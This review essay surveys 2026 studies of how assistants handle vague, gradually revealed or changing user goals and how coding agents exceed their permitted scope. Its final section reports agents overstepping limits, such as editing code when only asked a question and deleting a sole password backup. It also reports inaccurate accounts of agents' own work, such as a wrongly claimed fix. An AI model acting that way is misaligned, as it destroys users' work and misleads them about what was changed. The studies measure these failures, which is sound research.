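The training may still help users who know what they want but haven't said it. In tests with CollabLLM's type of simulated user, DiscoverLLM's final documents were closer to the goal article than any other model's. Their similarity score was 0.274 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.239 for the untrained model and 0.214 for CollabLLM. On ambiguous factual questions, DiscoverLLM did about as well as CollabLLM.

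### Results by task and model

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on creative writing, news articles and drawings made with code. For each task, they took 500 finished works and simulated a conversation about each. At every turn, two other models each proposed a reply, and the reply with the higher reward continued the conversation.

Llama and Qwen learned from these conversations in up to three stages. Supervised training taught them to imitate the chosen replies. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, then made the chosen replies more likely relative to the rejected ones. Qwen also had a final stage in which it generated several replies and learned from their rewards.

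The test used 100 other works per task and five-turn conversations. The discovery score is the share of intents the simulated user had discovered by the end, excluding those revealed by every model or by none. The satisfaction score is the share of the most specific intents that a final draft met, according to a judge model. The table compares the best trained version with the best alternative on each score.

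| Task | Model | Discovery: best alternative | Discovery: best trained | Satisfaction: best alternative | Satisfaction: best trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | Llama | 38.2 | 42.4 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Creative writing | Qwen | 39.0 | 45.2 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
| News articles | Llama | 49.1 | 49.0 | 36.0 | 35.9 |
| News articles | Qwen | 41.3 | 48.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 |
| Drawings | Llama | 45.6 | 51.6 | 32.5 | 37.0 |
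| Drawings | Qwen | 47.0 | 48.9 | 35.6 | 38.8 |

These comparisons slightly overstate the method's benefit because they use the best version for each task, whereas a developer would have to choose one version for all of them. For example, Qwen with supervised training and DPO scored 42.6 for discovery on drawings, below the untrained model's 47.0.

Training did not raise Llama's discovery score on news articles, although the trained model used 11% fewer tokens. Kim and colleagues explain that news articles share conventions that a draft has to follow first, and the trained models varied those too. That cannot be the full explanation, since Qwen gained almost seven points on the same articles.

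The researchers also tested Llama, which had been trained only on creative writing, on five new kinds of work. Its results improved for travel plans, research abstracts, image prompts and website components, but not for chart code, where CollabLLM did slightly better. The test included only ten works of each kind, so the evidence about any one kind is weak.

Even the best models satisfied fewer than 40% of the detailed intents. Five turns may be too few for a user who starts with so little, and the options models offered were often too similar to help.

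### Too much finishing and too much exploring

The researchers had a language model label each of the Qwen versions' creative-writing turns "convergent" if it gave a single draft, or "divergent" if it gave several options or asked questions. They then looked at each run of three turns.

The untrained model produced three convergent turns in a row 91% of the time. It typically kept revising the same story while the user remained vaguely dissatisfied. After supervised training, the model diverged too much instead, producing three divergent turns in a row 43% of the time. The supervised model's discovery score was 34.9, slightly below the untrained model's 35.2.

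Constant exploring fails because users can discover many intents only after settling on a broader one. Luis has to settle on "personal but composed" before he can discover that he wants restraint, and he may need to read a full paragraph in that tone to notice. An assistant that keeps offering new tones never takes him that far. The version trained in all three stages had the most balanced mix of turns and the highest discovery score, 45.2.

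A judge would have missed the problem from the interactivity score, which rose from 36 to 90 out of 100 after supervised training. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) describes a similar weakness in CollabLLM-style scores. Two replies to a request for a comedy film scored 0.9 and 0.8 for interactivity, but one reduced uncertainty about the user's taste more than twice as much as the other.

A prompt to help users discover what they wanted had opposite effects on the two models. Qwen responded with concrete options, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user could not answer, and its score on drawings fell from 45.6 to 40.0. CollabLLM also scored below the untrained Llama on all three tasks, for much the same reason.

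This result depends partly on the simulator, whose rules make open questions useless for undiscovered intents. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) provide evidence that real people behave this way. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, such as its neckline and material. Every participant needed help with at least one question. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

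DiscoverLLM gives explanations no special role, but users need them to make some choices. A shopper may be able to tell which colour they like by looking at two shirts, but not whether they would prefer viscose or lyocell. An assistant that has learned only to show options could leave that shopper comparing fabrics they do not understand.

### The study with 75 people

Kim and colleagues also recruited 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay. Each used one of three versions of Qwen: untrained, prompted, or trained with supervised learning and DPO. Participants chose a topic from a list and received no preparation, so that they would start with a rough idea, as many real users do.

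Of the people who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If each group had 25 people, as these percentages suggest, 21 people gave DiscoverLLM that rating and 20 gave it to the untrained model. A difference of one person is too small to show that people preferred DiscoverLLM to the untrained model.

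Participants who used DiscoverLLM were also more satisfied with their final text, and they gave high ratings by the third turn, earlier than the other groups did. They took no more time than the other groups, and their times varied less from person to person.

Some participants felt the model had "anticipated what I was thinking", but others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised". It also made some overly drastic changes, such as deleting an idea the user had asked it to adjust. People using the untrained model complained of generic text and minor revisions, and some using the prompted model felt it wasted time before starting.

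Every participant had to continue for at least eight turns, as in CollabLLM's study, so someone like Dana, who might have left happily after two, could not. Both studies can therefore show whether people enjoyed a long collaboration, but not whether the assistant would have recognised that the work was done.

Kim and colleagues also used the conversations to test their model's assumption that users only make their intents more specific and never abandon one. A language model flagged possible reversals, and the researchers checked each by hand. They found a real reversal in 4 of the 75 conversations (5.3%). One user moved from fantasy to something "grounded in reality", and another asked for free verse and later wanted it to rhyme.

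The assumption seems reasonable for short writing sessions. But with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 13%, and the researchers would have missed any reversal the language model did not flag. The sessions also averaged only 15 minutes, and Luis has more time to change his mind if he works on his essay for a week.

When reversals do happen, an assistant has to drop the old requirement as well as add the new one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that average task scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more information that the user had replaced or withdrawn. DiscoverLLM's training doesn't include such reversals.

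### What finished works leave out

A finished story does not show which openings its writer discarded or the order in which the ideas came. DiscoverLLM's trees always run from general to specific, but a writer may start with one exact image and work out much later what the story is about.

Each tree also leads to a single finished work, while Luis might have been equally happy with a restrained essay or a funny one. A simulated user whose tree came from the restrained essay would treat the funny one as close to the goal at most. So the assistant learns to find one hidden answer, although a real user may have several acceptable ones or none yet. Because the tree is fixed, the assistant cannot earn rewards in training by steering the user towards something else.

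Some open-ended goals never produce a finished work from which DiscoverLLM's simulation could build a tree. Evening conversations in Spanish don't, and neither does an essay that Luis abandons because writing the first page made him want to phone his brother instead. The simulation would count that phone call as a failure to discover the rest of the tree, but *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that finding a more important goal may be a good outcome even if people complete fewer tasks.

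People also learn about their goals outside the conversation. Luis may reread an old letter and return knowing what he wants to say, but the simulated user can discover intents only through the assistant's replies. An assistant trained only with such users has no reason to suggest that Luis take a break.

### Training the decision to stop exploring

Most of the later 2026 training methods concern whether to ask or answer, rather than whether to explore or finish. *PACT* (2026), which deals with robots that help people, has an unusually explicit reward. The reward is 1 for going ahead correctly, −1 for going ahead when a question was needed, 1 − c for a necessary question, and −c for an unnecessary one, where c is the penalty for asking.

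If q is the probability that a question is necessary and c is the penalty for asking, then asking has an expected reward of q − c and going ahead has an expected reward of 1 − 2q. Asking is therefore better when q is above (1 + c)/3. With a penalty of 0.2, for example, the robot should ask when q is above 0.4.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards the timing and usefulness of questions separately. The model asked good questions but rarely when trained with only the usefulness reward, and asked more often but less productively with only the timing reward. *CLEAT* (2026) tests its model on both vague and complete instructions. The model asked a question in response to 86% of the vague instructions and made the right decision on 84% of all instructions.

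In a long conversation, a good final result does not show which replies contributed to it. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a second model to estimate each turn's contribution from the final outcome. They report better training results in maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation. This method might help an assistant learn that an early set of openings led to Luis's final essay, provided that the outcome measures what Luis came to want.

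A poorly chosen reward could discourage the assistant from exploring at all. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a reward that combines task performance with a penalty for more turns and longer messages. This suits Dana, but a heavy penalty would push the assistant to finish too soon for Luis.

Large models may already tend to do this. Saracay and colleagues tested five models as shopping assistants, with simulated users who needed examples or explanations to form some preferences. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of the conversations after two of a possible five turns, then focused on searching the catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the user to the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference in advance, but only 27.6% when it had to help the user form them. The researchers leave training with such users to future work.

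A more realistic simulated user might also help. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that assistants gained an advantage with real people when trained with a model tuned on real users' messages, but almost none when trained with a model prompted to play the user.

With two changes, DiscoverLLM's simulator could train the assistant to decide whether to explore or finish. Some simulated users could start with every intent discovered, like Dana, and the reward could include a point for each intent that a draft satisfies for the first time. If Dana's essay met 12 requirements and had a length penalty of 0.4, it would earn 11.6 instead of −0.4. The simulator already records which intents a draft has satisfied, so the second change needs no new measurements. With both types of user in training, the assistant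 would have to learn to tell from the conversation which type it was helping.

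## Failures when a request unfolds over several turns

An assistant can fail even when the user has a complete, bounded goal, if the user reveals it a little at a time. Dana might ask for an essay, mention a 500-word limit in her second message, and ask for a plain tone in her third. By then the assistant may have written a draft based on its own guesses, and some of those guesses may stay in the final version.

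*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by giving models the same tasks in one message and then over several. Its scores are out of date because they come from older models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but other researchers have reused the method on newer ones.

### Splitting a complete request

The researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests. A language model split each one into pieces and reworded them as things a user might say, and the researchers checked and edited the results. The first piece states the general aim, and each of the others adds one detail. To make sure nothing important was lost, they kept an instruction only if models given the list of pieces scored at least 80% as high as they did on the original.

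A simulated user had all the pieces of the request and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. Nobody told the assistant that more details were coming. The study used five types of conversation.

| Type | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
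| Concat | All the pieces in one message, as a list |
| Sharded | One piece per message |
| Recap | One piece per message, then a last message repeating them all |
| Snowball | One new piece per message, along with all the earlier ones |

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving elementary maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. The main experiment compared the first three types of conversation. It used 15 models and ran each instruction ten times, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

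### How much the scores fell

Laban and colleagues describe the drop in three ways. Their introduction gives an average fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score. The 90% cannot be a plain average over all six tasks, because no model scored above 55% on captions or summaries even with complete instructions. Their abstract gives 39%, which they calculated by finding the percentage of its score that each model lost on each task, then averaging those percentages. This figure matches the detailed results for the 15 models. The caption to their opening chart gives 35%, with no explanation of the calculation.

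The Concat conversations, which serve as the control, give the assistant the same reworded pieces as the Sharded ones, but all at once. Models kept 95.1% of their original score with Concat, so the rewording explains little of the drop in Sharded conversations. Most of the loss comes from receiving the pieces over several turns.

The researchers also measured models' aptitude and unreliability separately. Aptitude is a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. In Sharded conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On average, about 50 points separated the best and worst runs of the same instruction.

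Suppose a model's average score on ten instructions falls from 90% to 60%. It might have lost aptitude, meaning it now fails three more of them every time. Or it might have lost reliability, meaning it can still solve nine of them, but not on every attempt. The results look more like a loss of reliability, so a user whose conversation goes badly may succeed by starting again with the same information.

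In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused the problem. But neither model did noticeably worse at translation when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, because the models could translate each sentence separately. The researchers expect losses when each new detail changes the whole answer, as a change of tone does in Dana's essay.

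### An early guess that survives

In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The pieces below follow the study's split of the problem, but the answers are invented to show how an early guess can persist.

| Piece revealed | Assistant's answer | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
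| How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight? | 45 minutes | Guesses 15 minutes to dress and 30 to make snowballs |
| The fight is with his sister | 45 minutes | Changes nothing |
| He makes 20 snowballs an hour | 1 hour 15 minutes | Guesses that 20 are enough, and adds the 15 minutes |
| He wants 60 in total | 3 hours 15 minutes | Corrects the number, and adds the 15 minutes |
| 2 melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours 15 minutes | Corrects the rate, and adds the 15 minutes |

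The assistant uses every new fact correctly. But the user never mentions getting dressed, so nothing contradicts the assistant's first guess, and it stays in the final answer. If all five pieces of information had arrived together, the assistant would have had less reason to invent those 15 minutes.

Laban and colleagues found that models often propose a full answer before they have the details, then rely too heavily on it. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies that introduced further assumptions. The study included two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and their performance dropped about as much as the other models' did. Their replies were also 33% longer on average.

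The Recap conversations offer some evidence that the earlier turns hurt performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the list of pieces in a single message, but 76.6% when a similar list came at the end of a conversation. It had all the information in both cases, so the earlier turns probably caused the difference of about 14 points.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this more directly by editing finished conversations. After running all six tasks on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, they replaced the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model answer the last message again. Across 2,973 conversations, the score rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

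The effect varied between conversations. The researchers picked 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than with the complete instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, though most individual replacements changed nothing. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so some of the improvements may be luck. Repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies worked equally well, so shortening the conversation does not explain the benefit.

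*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports results on deliberately difficult cases that fit this explanation. The results are consistent with conversation history harming a model's performance separately from any effect of splitting the task across turns.

### The Intent Mismatch account

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute these failures to a gap between what users say and what models assume. They consider early guessing a reasonable result of training that rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. The problem begins when the user adds a detail without objecting to the guess, and the model treats this as agreement. In the snowball example, the assistant would treat the user's silence about getting dressed as acceptance of the 15 minutes.

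They divide the work into inferring the intent and carrying it out:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation), summed over the possible intents

Suppose a model understands only 53% of its tasks and solves 91% of those. If it always fails when it misunderstands, it succeeds on about 48% of all tasks. Better problem-solving alone could raise that to at most 53%.

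Their remedy is a mediator, a second language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to work from. To guide the mediator, another model compares failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks and writes general rules. One rule is that a user who has not explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it. The researchers used five examples from each task to produce these rules and excluded them from the test.

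They tested three models on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. They also put the pieces in a logical order to avoid confusing the models with details that came too soon.

| Model | Complete request | One piece per message | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The 91.1% is the average of GPT-5.2's four task scores, but the paper prints 92.7%. The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. With GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the score only to 54.7%, and a memory system that retrieved relevant facts raised it to 56.5%. So reminding the model of what the user had said helped much less than working out what the user now wanted.

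The mediator's success still leaves the cause in dispute, because rewriting the request both clarifies the intent and removes the assistant's earlier answers from the model's input. The formula assumes that those answers stop mattering once the intent is clear, but the Recap result suggests that they still matter.

### Users who revise their intent

In the experiments described so far, later messages only add details. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also simulated users who change what they asked for. A user who asked for a restaurant in New York might revise the request to Brooklyn, or switch tasks and ask to book a table.

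To build these conversations, the researchers started with a test question that had a known answer and worked backwards. They invented wrong details for the user to correct later, and earlier tasks that could lead to the final one. The last request always matched the original question, so the original scoring still applied. These are the results for GPT 5.5:

| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Research questions |
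|---|---|---|---|
| None: complete request in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Two steps revealing details | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| Two of each | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% |

Switching tasks hurt performance most in maths and database queries, but revealing details gradually hurt it more on research questions. There were 200 maths problems and 100 questions of each of the other kinds, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

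The changes mattered more than the number of messages. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on maths in conversations with four user messages. Its score was about the same (87.5%) with three more messages that repeated earlier ones, but fell to 82.0% with three more changes.

Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent after each message. It was right 98% of the time with two steps of revealing and 96% with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that inferring intent is a separate source of failure.

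Even when the researchers restated the user's exact current request at every turn, GPT 5.5 scored 75% on database queries with two switches, up from 65% without the restatement but below the 80% it reached with a single message. By that measure, about a third of the loss remained when the model no longer had to infer the user's intent, though the old conversation could still distract it.

### Whether larger models can close the gap

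Liu and colleagues claim that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem alone. They argue that users leave out information, so a larger model only becomes better at guessing what an average user would want. They also reanalysed the 2025 scores and found that "degradation" stayed at about 60% across models of different sizes.

That figure appears to be a misreading. In the 2025 results, models kept about 60% of their score. The average loss was 39%, with a range of 34% to 50%. Still, larger models had no clear advantage. The small Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.5%, and GPT-4.1 lost 38.2%.

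The argument about missing information is stronger early in a conversation than at the end, because in these experiments the user has revealed everything by the last piece of the request. The mediator often works out the right request from the same conversation with the help of a few general rules, so a better-trained assistant could learn to do so too.

A small experiment by Tack and colleagues supports this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on maths conversations with changing requests. Its score on these rose from 64% to 76%, while its score on complete requests barely changed, from 94% to 95%. Size also made some difference among the GPT 5.4 models. GPT 5.4 and its mini version coped about equally well with changing requests, but the score of the smallest version, nano, dropped substantially more. All three did almost equally well on complete requests.

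Retests from September 2026 found that the size of the loss varies widely. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the splitting method to factual questions, with systems that look up documents before answering. They tested ten models in 1.5 million simulated conversations. When the systems searched for documents using all the user's messages so far, the average score fell from 43.6 to 38.5 out of 100, a relative loss of 11.7%. Unreliability rose by 47%, also less than in 2025.

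GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points on average when requests unfolded over several turns. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, so a large loss is not inevitable, although its answers became almost twice as unreliable. The scoring may also overstate how well models do in conversations, because it counts the best answer a model gives at any point, and a conversation gives it several chances to answer.

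The all-at-once control gave a different result here. Without document search, models lost 4.0 points in total, 2.5 from rewording the question and 1.5 from spreading it over several messages. With some search methods, rewording caused a much larger loss because the new wording retrieved the wrong documents. A developer who saw only the total loss might try to improve how the model handles several messages when the problem was in the search.

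Li and colleagues likewise found that the loss depended on the task and the model, and that a high score on complete requests did not predict a small loss in conversation. In November 2026, *ToolTurns* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The follow-ups were new requests that depended on the conversation, and the judge could not see some of the earlier evidence, so the drop does not measure the effect of conversation alone.

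Scale alone has not removed the problem, but the evidence does not show that better models cannot remove it. Comparing scores across studies is risky. GPT-5.2 fell from 94.5% to 69.6% on maths in Liu and colleagues' test, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 99% to 96% when Tack and colleagues revealed details in two steps. The newer model may be better, or the second test may have been easier.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

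When a user rejects an answer, the rejection doesn't show which earlier message the assistant misunderstood. The mistake remains if the assistant continues, but starting again also discards everything it got right. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) present Loci, a method for finding the mistake and removing only that.

Suppose a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant notes that the flight must leave before six. Every flight it proposes will be wrong. Loci considers each flight the user might want and checks which of the assistant's notes would exclude it. It then scores each note by the probability that it has ruled out the right flight:

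cᵢ = Σ b(x) [1 − ℓᵢ(x)], summed over the possible targets x

Here b(x) is the probability that x is the target, given the notes and the rejection, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if x is consistent with note i and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the assistant has notes about the time, price and airport, and three equally likely flights remain after the rejection. Two conflict only with the note about time, and the third conflicts with the notes about price and airport. Each note is 90% reliable, so Loci multiplies a flight's weight by 0.9 for each note it satisfies and by 0.1 for each note it conflicts with. The first two flights each have a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the third has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The first two flights have 0.162 of the total weight of 0.171, so the probability that the note about time is wrong is about 95%. For each of the other notes, it is about 5%.

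If the highest score is low, Loci keeps the notes and continues. If it is intermediate, Loci asks the user to confirm the suspect note, and if it is very high, Loci deletes the note. This is a value-of-information decision because checking takes up a turn, but deleting a correct note may mean asking for the same information again.

The researchers first tested Loci on a guessing game in which they introduced mistakes. At the highest error rate, its top suspect was a real mistake in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. They then let Llama 3.1 8B ask its own questions and make its own mistakes. Across four categories of things to guess, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative.

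The model was much worse at finding its own mistakes. When Llama ranked the suspect notes and the user confirmed each one, recovery took longer than with Loci's ranking, which reduced the number of extra turns by 41% on average. This may be because whatever caused the model to misread a message also affects its diagnosis.

Loci helps more when starting over would take many turns. In the free-form guessing game, restarting took 41.8 extra turns on average and Loci took 8.1. In dialogues about requirements such as a hotel's price and area, restarting took 3.2 and Loci took 2.6. Dana could restate her three requirements in one message, so starting a new conversation might be the easiest fix for her.

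### When the goal is still forming

The simulated users in these studies all end with a complete, fixed goal. In the 2025 experiments, they start with that goal and reveal it gradually. Tack and colleagues let the request change, but they choose the final version before writing the earlier messages. The results therefore measure how well an assistant pieces together and updates a specification. They apply much better to Dana than to Luis, who has no complete request to put in a single message for comparison.

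Laban and colleagues also studied only analytical tasks, leaving open whether models' performance drops as much in creative writing. Luis probably faces some of the same problems. If he rejects an emotional draft, its structure and recurring phrases may persist in every later version because the draft remains in the assistant's context.

But the assistant should still give him early answers, because he needs disposable drafts to react to. In the maths problem, a premature answer doesn't help in this way, because the simulated user already knows every detail.

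A mediator could make things worse by filling in choices the user has not made. If Luis writes "sad, but not like that", then to make the request complete, the mediator would have to specify a tone he has not chosen. An assistant that saw only the rewritten version would not know that the tone was a guess. The mediator would need to leave undecided points open, but its current instructions to produce a "clear and complete" request do not encourage this.

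Loci has a similar limitation. Morosini and colleagues assume that the user has a fixed target from a finite list, and acknowledge that a rejection may mean the user's preferences have changed. If Luis turns down a funny opening he asked for yesterday, the assistant may have understood him correctly. Searching for a misunderstanding could lead it to delete a statement that was true when he made it and still explains how he reached his present view.

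When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with the result. This works for Dana because only her requirements matter. Luis would also need to include the openings he rejected, his reasons for rejecting them, and what he has not yet decided.

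## Failures of scope in coding agents

When an assistant misunderstands a writing request, the user gets a bad draft and can ask for another. A coding agent can do more harm because it edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Someone who asks "Why does this function return an empty list?" wants an explanation, but the agent may take the question as an order and rewrite the function. Someone else may ask for a one-line fix, and the agent may reorganise half the program. In both cases the goal is bounded, and the agent may even have understood it, but it misjudged how much the user allowed it to change.

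### Breakdowns in 20,574 coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. Of these, 14,789 came from chat histories that developers had saved in public projects with the tool SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers had agreed to share.

The researchers counted a breakdown only if the developer visibly objected to or corrected what the agent had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible breakdowns, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded those that the quotations did not support, which cut the list from 29,896 to 16,118. It then labelled each remaining breakdown by what went wrong, why, what damage resulted and who fixed it.

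Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. On another 100, the model's labels matched the experts' 84% of the time for the type of failure but only 72% for the cause. The experts had agreed with each other on the cause in only 65% of cases before discussing them, so the figures on causes are less certain.

An episode could have several labels. The most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction, which happened in 38.33% of episodes. The agent misread what the developer wanted in 26.95%, and did more than the developer had requested, which the study calls "self-initiated overreach", in 10.20%. Of the overreach episodes, 39.29% also involved misread intent, so about a third of all episodes involved misread intent, overreach, or both.

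In 44.10% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intent, the developer had left an important gap in the request and the agent filled it with a plausible guess. In 66.99% of overreach cases, the cause given is that the agent "chose to do more than asked", which mostly restates the problem. A log rarely shows whether an agent misunderstood the limits of a request or ignored them.

### Two questions that agents misread

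In one session, a developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent assumed that landscape was a mistake, changed the whole document to a 4:3 ratio and said it had fixed the problem. The developer replied that they wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape. The agent had described 4:3 as portrait, but a 4:3 slide is also wider than it is tall, so the edit would not have done even what the agent thought the developer wanted. The developer now had to undo the change and still did not know why slide 2 looked different. Tang and colleagues label this episode both overreach and misread intent.

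In another session, a developer working on a web page asked "could we paginate?" The agent added infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the reader scrolls down, and called it pagination. The developer asked how to get to the next page, and the agent answered that there was no need. The study labels this misread intent caused by an underspecified request.

Both requests are questions, but the second developer evidently wanted a change and objected only to the kind of change. An agent therefore can't tell from a question mark whether it may edit. People often use "could we" to make a polite request, and they usually use "why" to ask for an explanation. The first developer needed an explanation, perhaps with an offer to change the slides. The agent could have asked the second developer whether they wanted page buttons or continuous scrolling.

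In the study's clearest example of a small task growing, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. Tang and colleagues count this as breaking the instruction to keep the change minimal, so the 10.20% figure leaves out some cases of agents doing too much.

### What visible objections leave out

A fix is visible in the logs for only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself without an objection in 2.99%. The 91.49% figure is high partly because the study used developers' objections to find breakdowns. Developers took over more often after overreach (13.33%), probably because pressing "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse.

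The method relies on developers' objections, so it misses unwanted edits that they silently undo or never notice. It may also undercount overreach specifically. GPT-5.4 was instructed not to record failures in work the agent had taken on by itself, such as reorganising code. The second pass then rejected about 2,060 claims because the agent had done something unrequested but the developer had shown no dissatisfaction, which is more than the roughly 1,640 overreach episodes that remained. Many of those extra actions may have been welcome, but the count clearly depends on how readily people complain.

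The percentages are also shares of breakdowns, not requests, so they do not show how often a question leads to an unwanted edit. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured this more directly. They cut off 100 real SWE-chat sessions partway through and had a language model continue each one as the user. This simulated user asked only questions, such as why something was slow or how feasible a feature would be, and never requested a change. Kimi K3 changed something in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, DeepSeek answered a question about feasibility with "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

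The model that judged these sessions counted every edit, even those to comments and documentation. A person who checked ten sessions disagreed with three of its judgments, each time because the edit did not affect how the program ran. Counting only edits that affect the program might cut the rates by almost half, but ten sessions are too few for a good estimate. Some questions were also ambiguous. "Is there a better way to implement this feature?" can be a request for information or a request to improve the feature, and in a similar case both readings appeared in Kimi's reasoning before it edited the file. Describing the better way and offering to implement it would have suited either reading.

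### Small tasks and large changes

*Adversarial Review* (2026) shows how caution that seems sensible can enlarge a task. Its method has a reviewer model and a critic model discuss a coding agent's work. On a task to add a single option to a tool that writes tables, the agent working alone made a 24-line change that passed the tests. With the other two models involved, the reviewer asked what would happen if the user called a separate reading function, and the critic did not reject the question as out of scope. The agent added the function, removed an existing setting, and produced a 32-line change that failed the tests.

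The two versions differ by only eight lines, so size alone would not have revealed the problem. A large change can also be entirely appropriate, as *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) found by examining 7,660 successful changes by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers had, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which many users would welcome.

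To find unnecessary code, the researchers undid each block of changes separately and reran the task's tests. By this measure, an average of about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unnecessary, compared with about 14% of the developers'. Of the agents' unnecessary blocks, 89% changed how the program behaved. In a second check, the agents had a higher share of unnecessary blocks than the developers, but that check favored the developers because it also counted a block as necessary if it had the same effect as the developers' version.

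Whether code is necessary is a separate question from whether the user permitted it. An agent that adds useful tests may go beyond the literal request without annoying anyone. But an agent that responds to a "why?" question by editing one line has made a change the user didn't ask for, even though the change is small.

### Removing the statement of permitted scope

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can show what an agent would have done if the request had been clearer, which logs cannot. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup containing the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. In one run, Claude Code deleted all five files. The benchmark uses fixed rules to check each run for such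 out-of-scope actions.

In the first experiment, Claude Code attempted 76 scenarios with and without a passage stating what the user had authorised. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The table shows how often it went out of scope with each of three models.

| Model used in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
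| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76 scenarios) comes from GLM-4.6, another company's model running inside Anthropic's software. The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the phrasing, files and other features. There, GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated scope and 11.8% of those with an explicit one, which is not a significant difference. Qu and colleagues treat the first result as an upper limit because they selected those 76 scenarios by hand. The small set also gave unstable results. With MiniMax-M2.7 and no stated scope, the rate was 21.1% in one version of the experiment and 6.6% in another.

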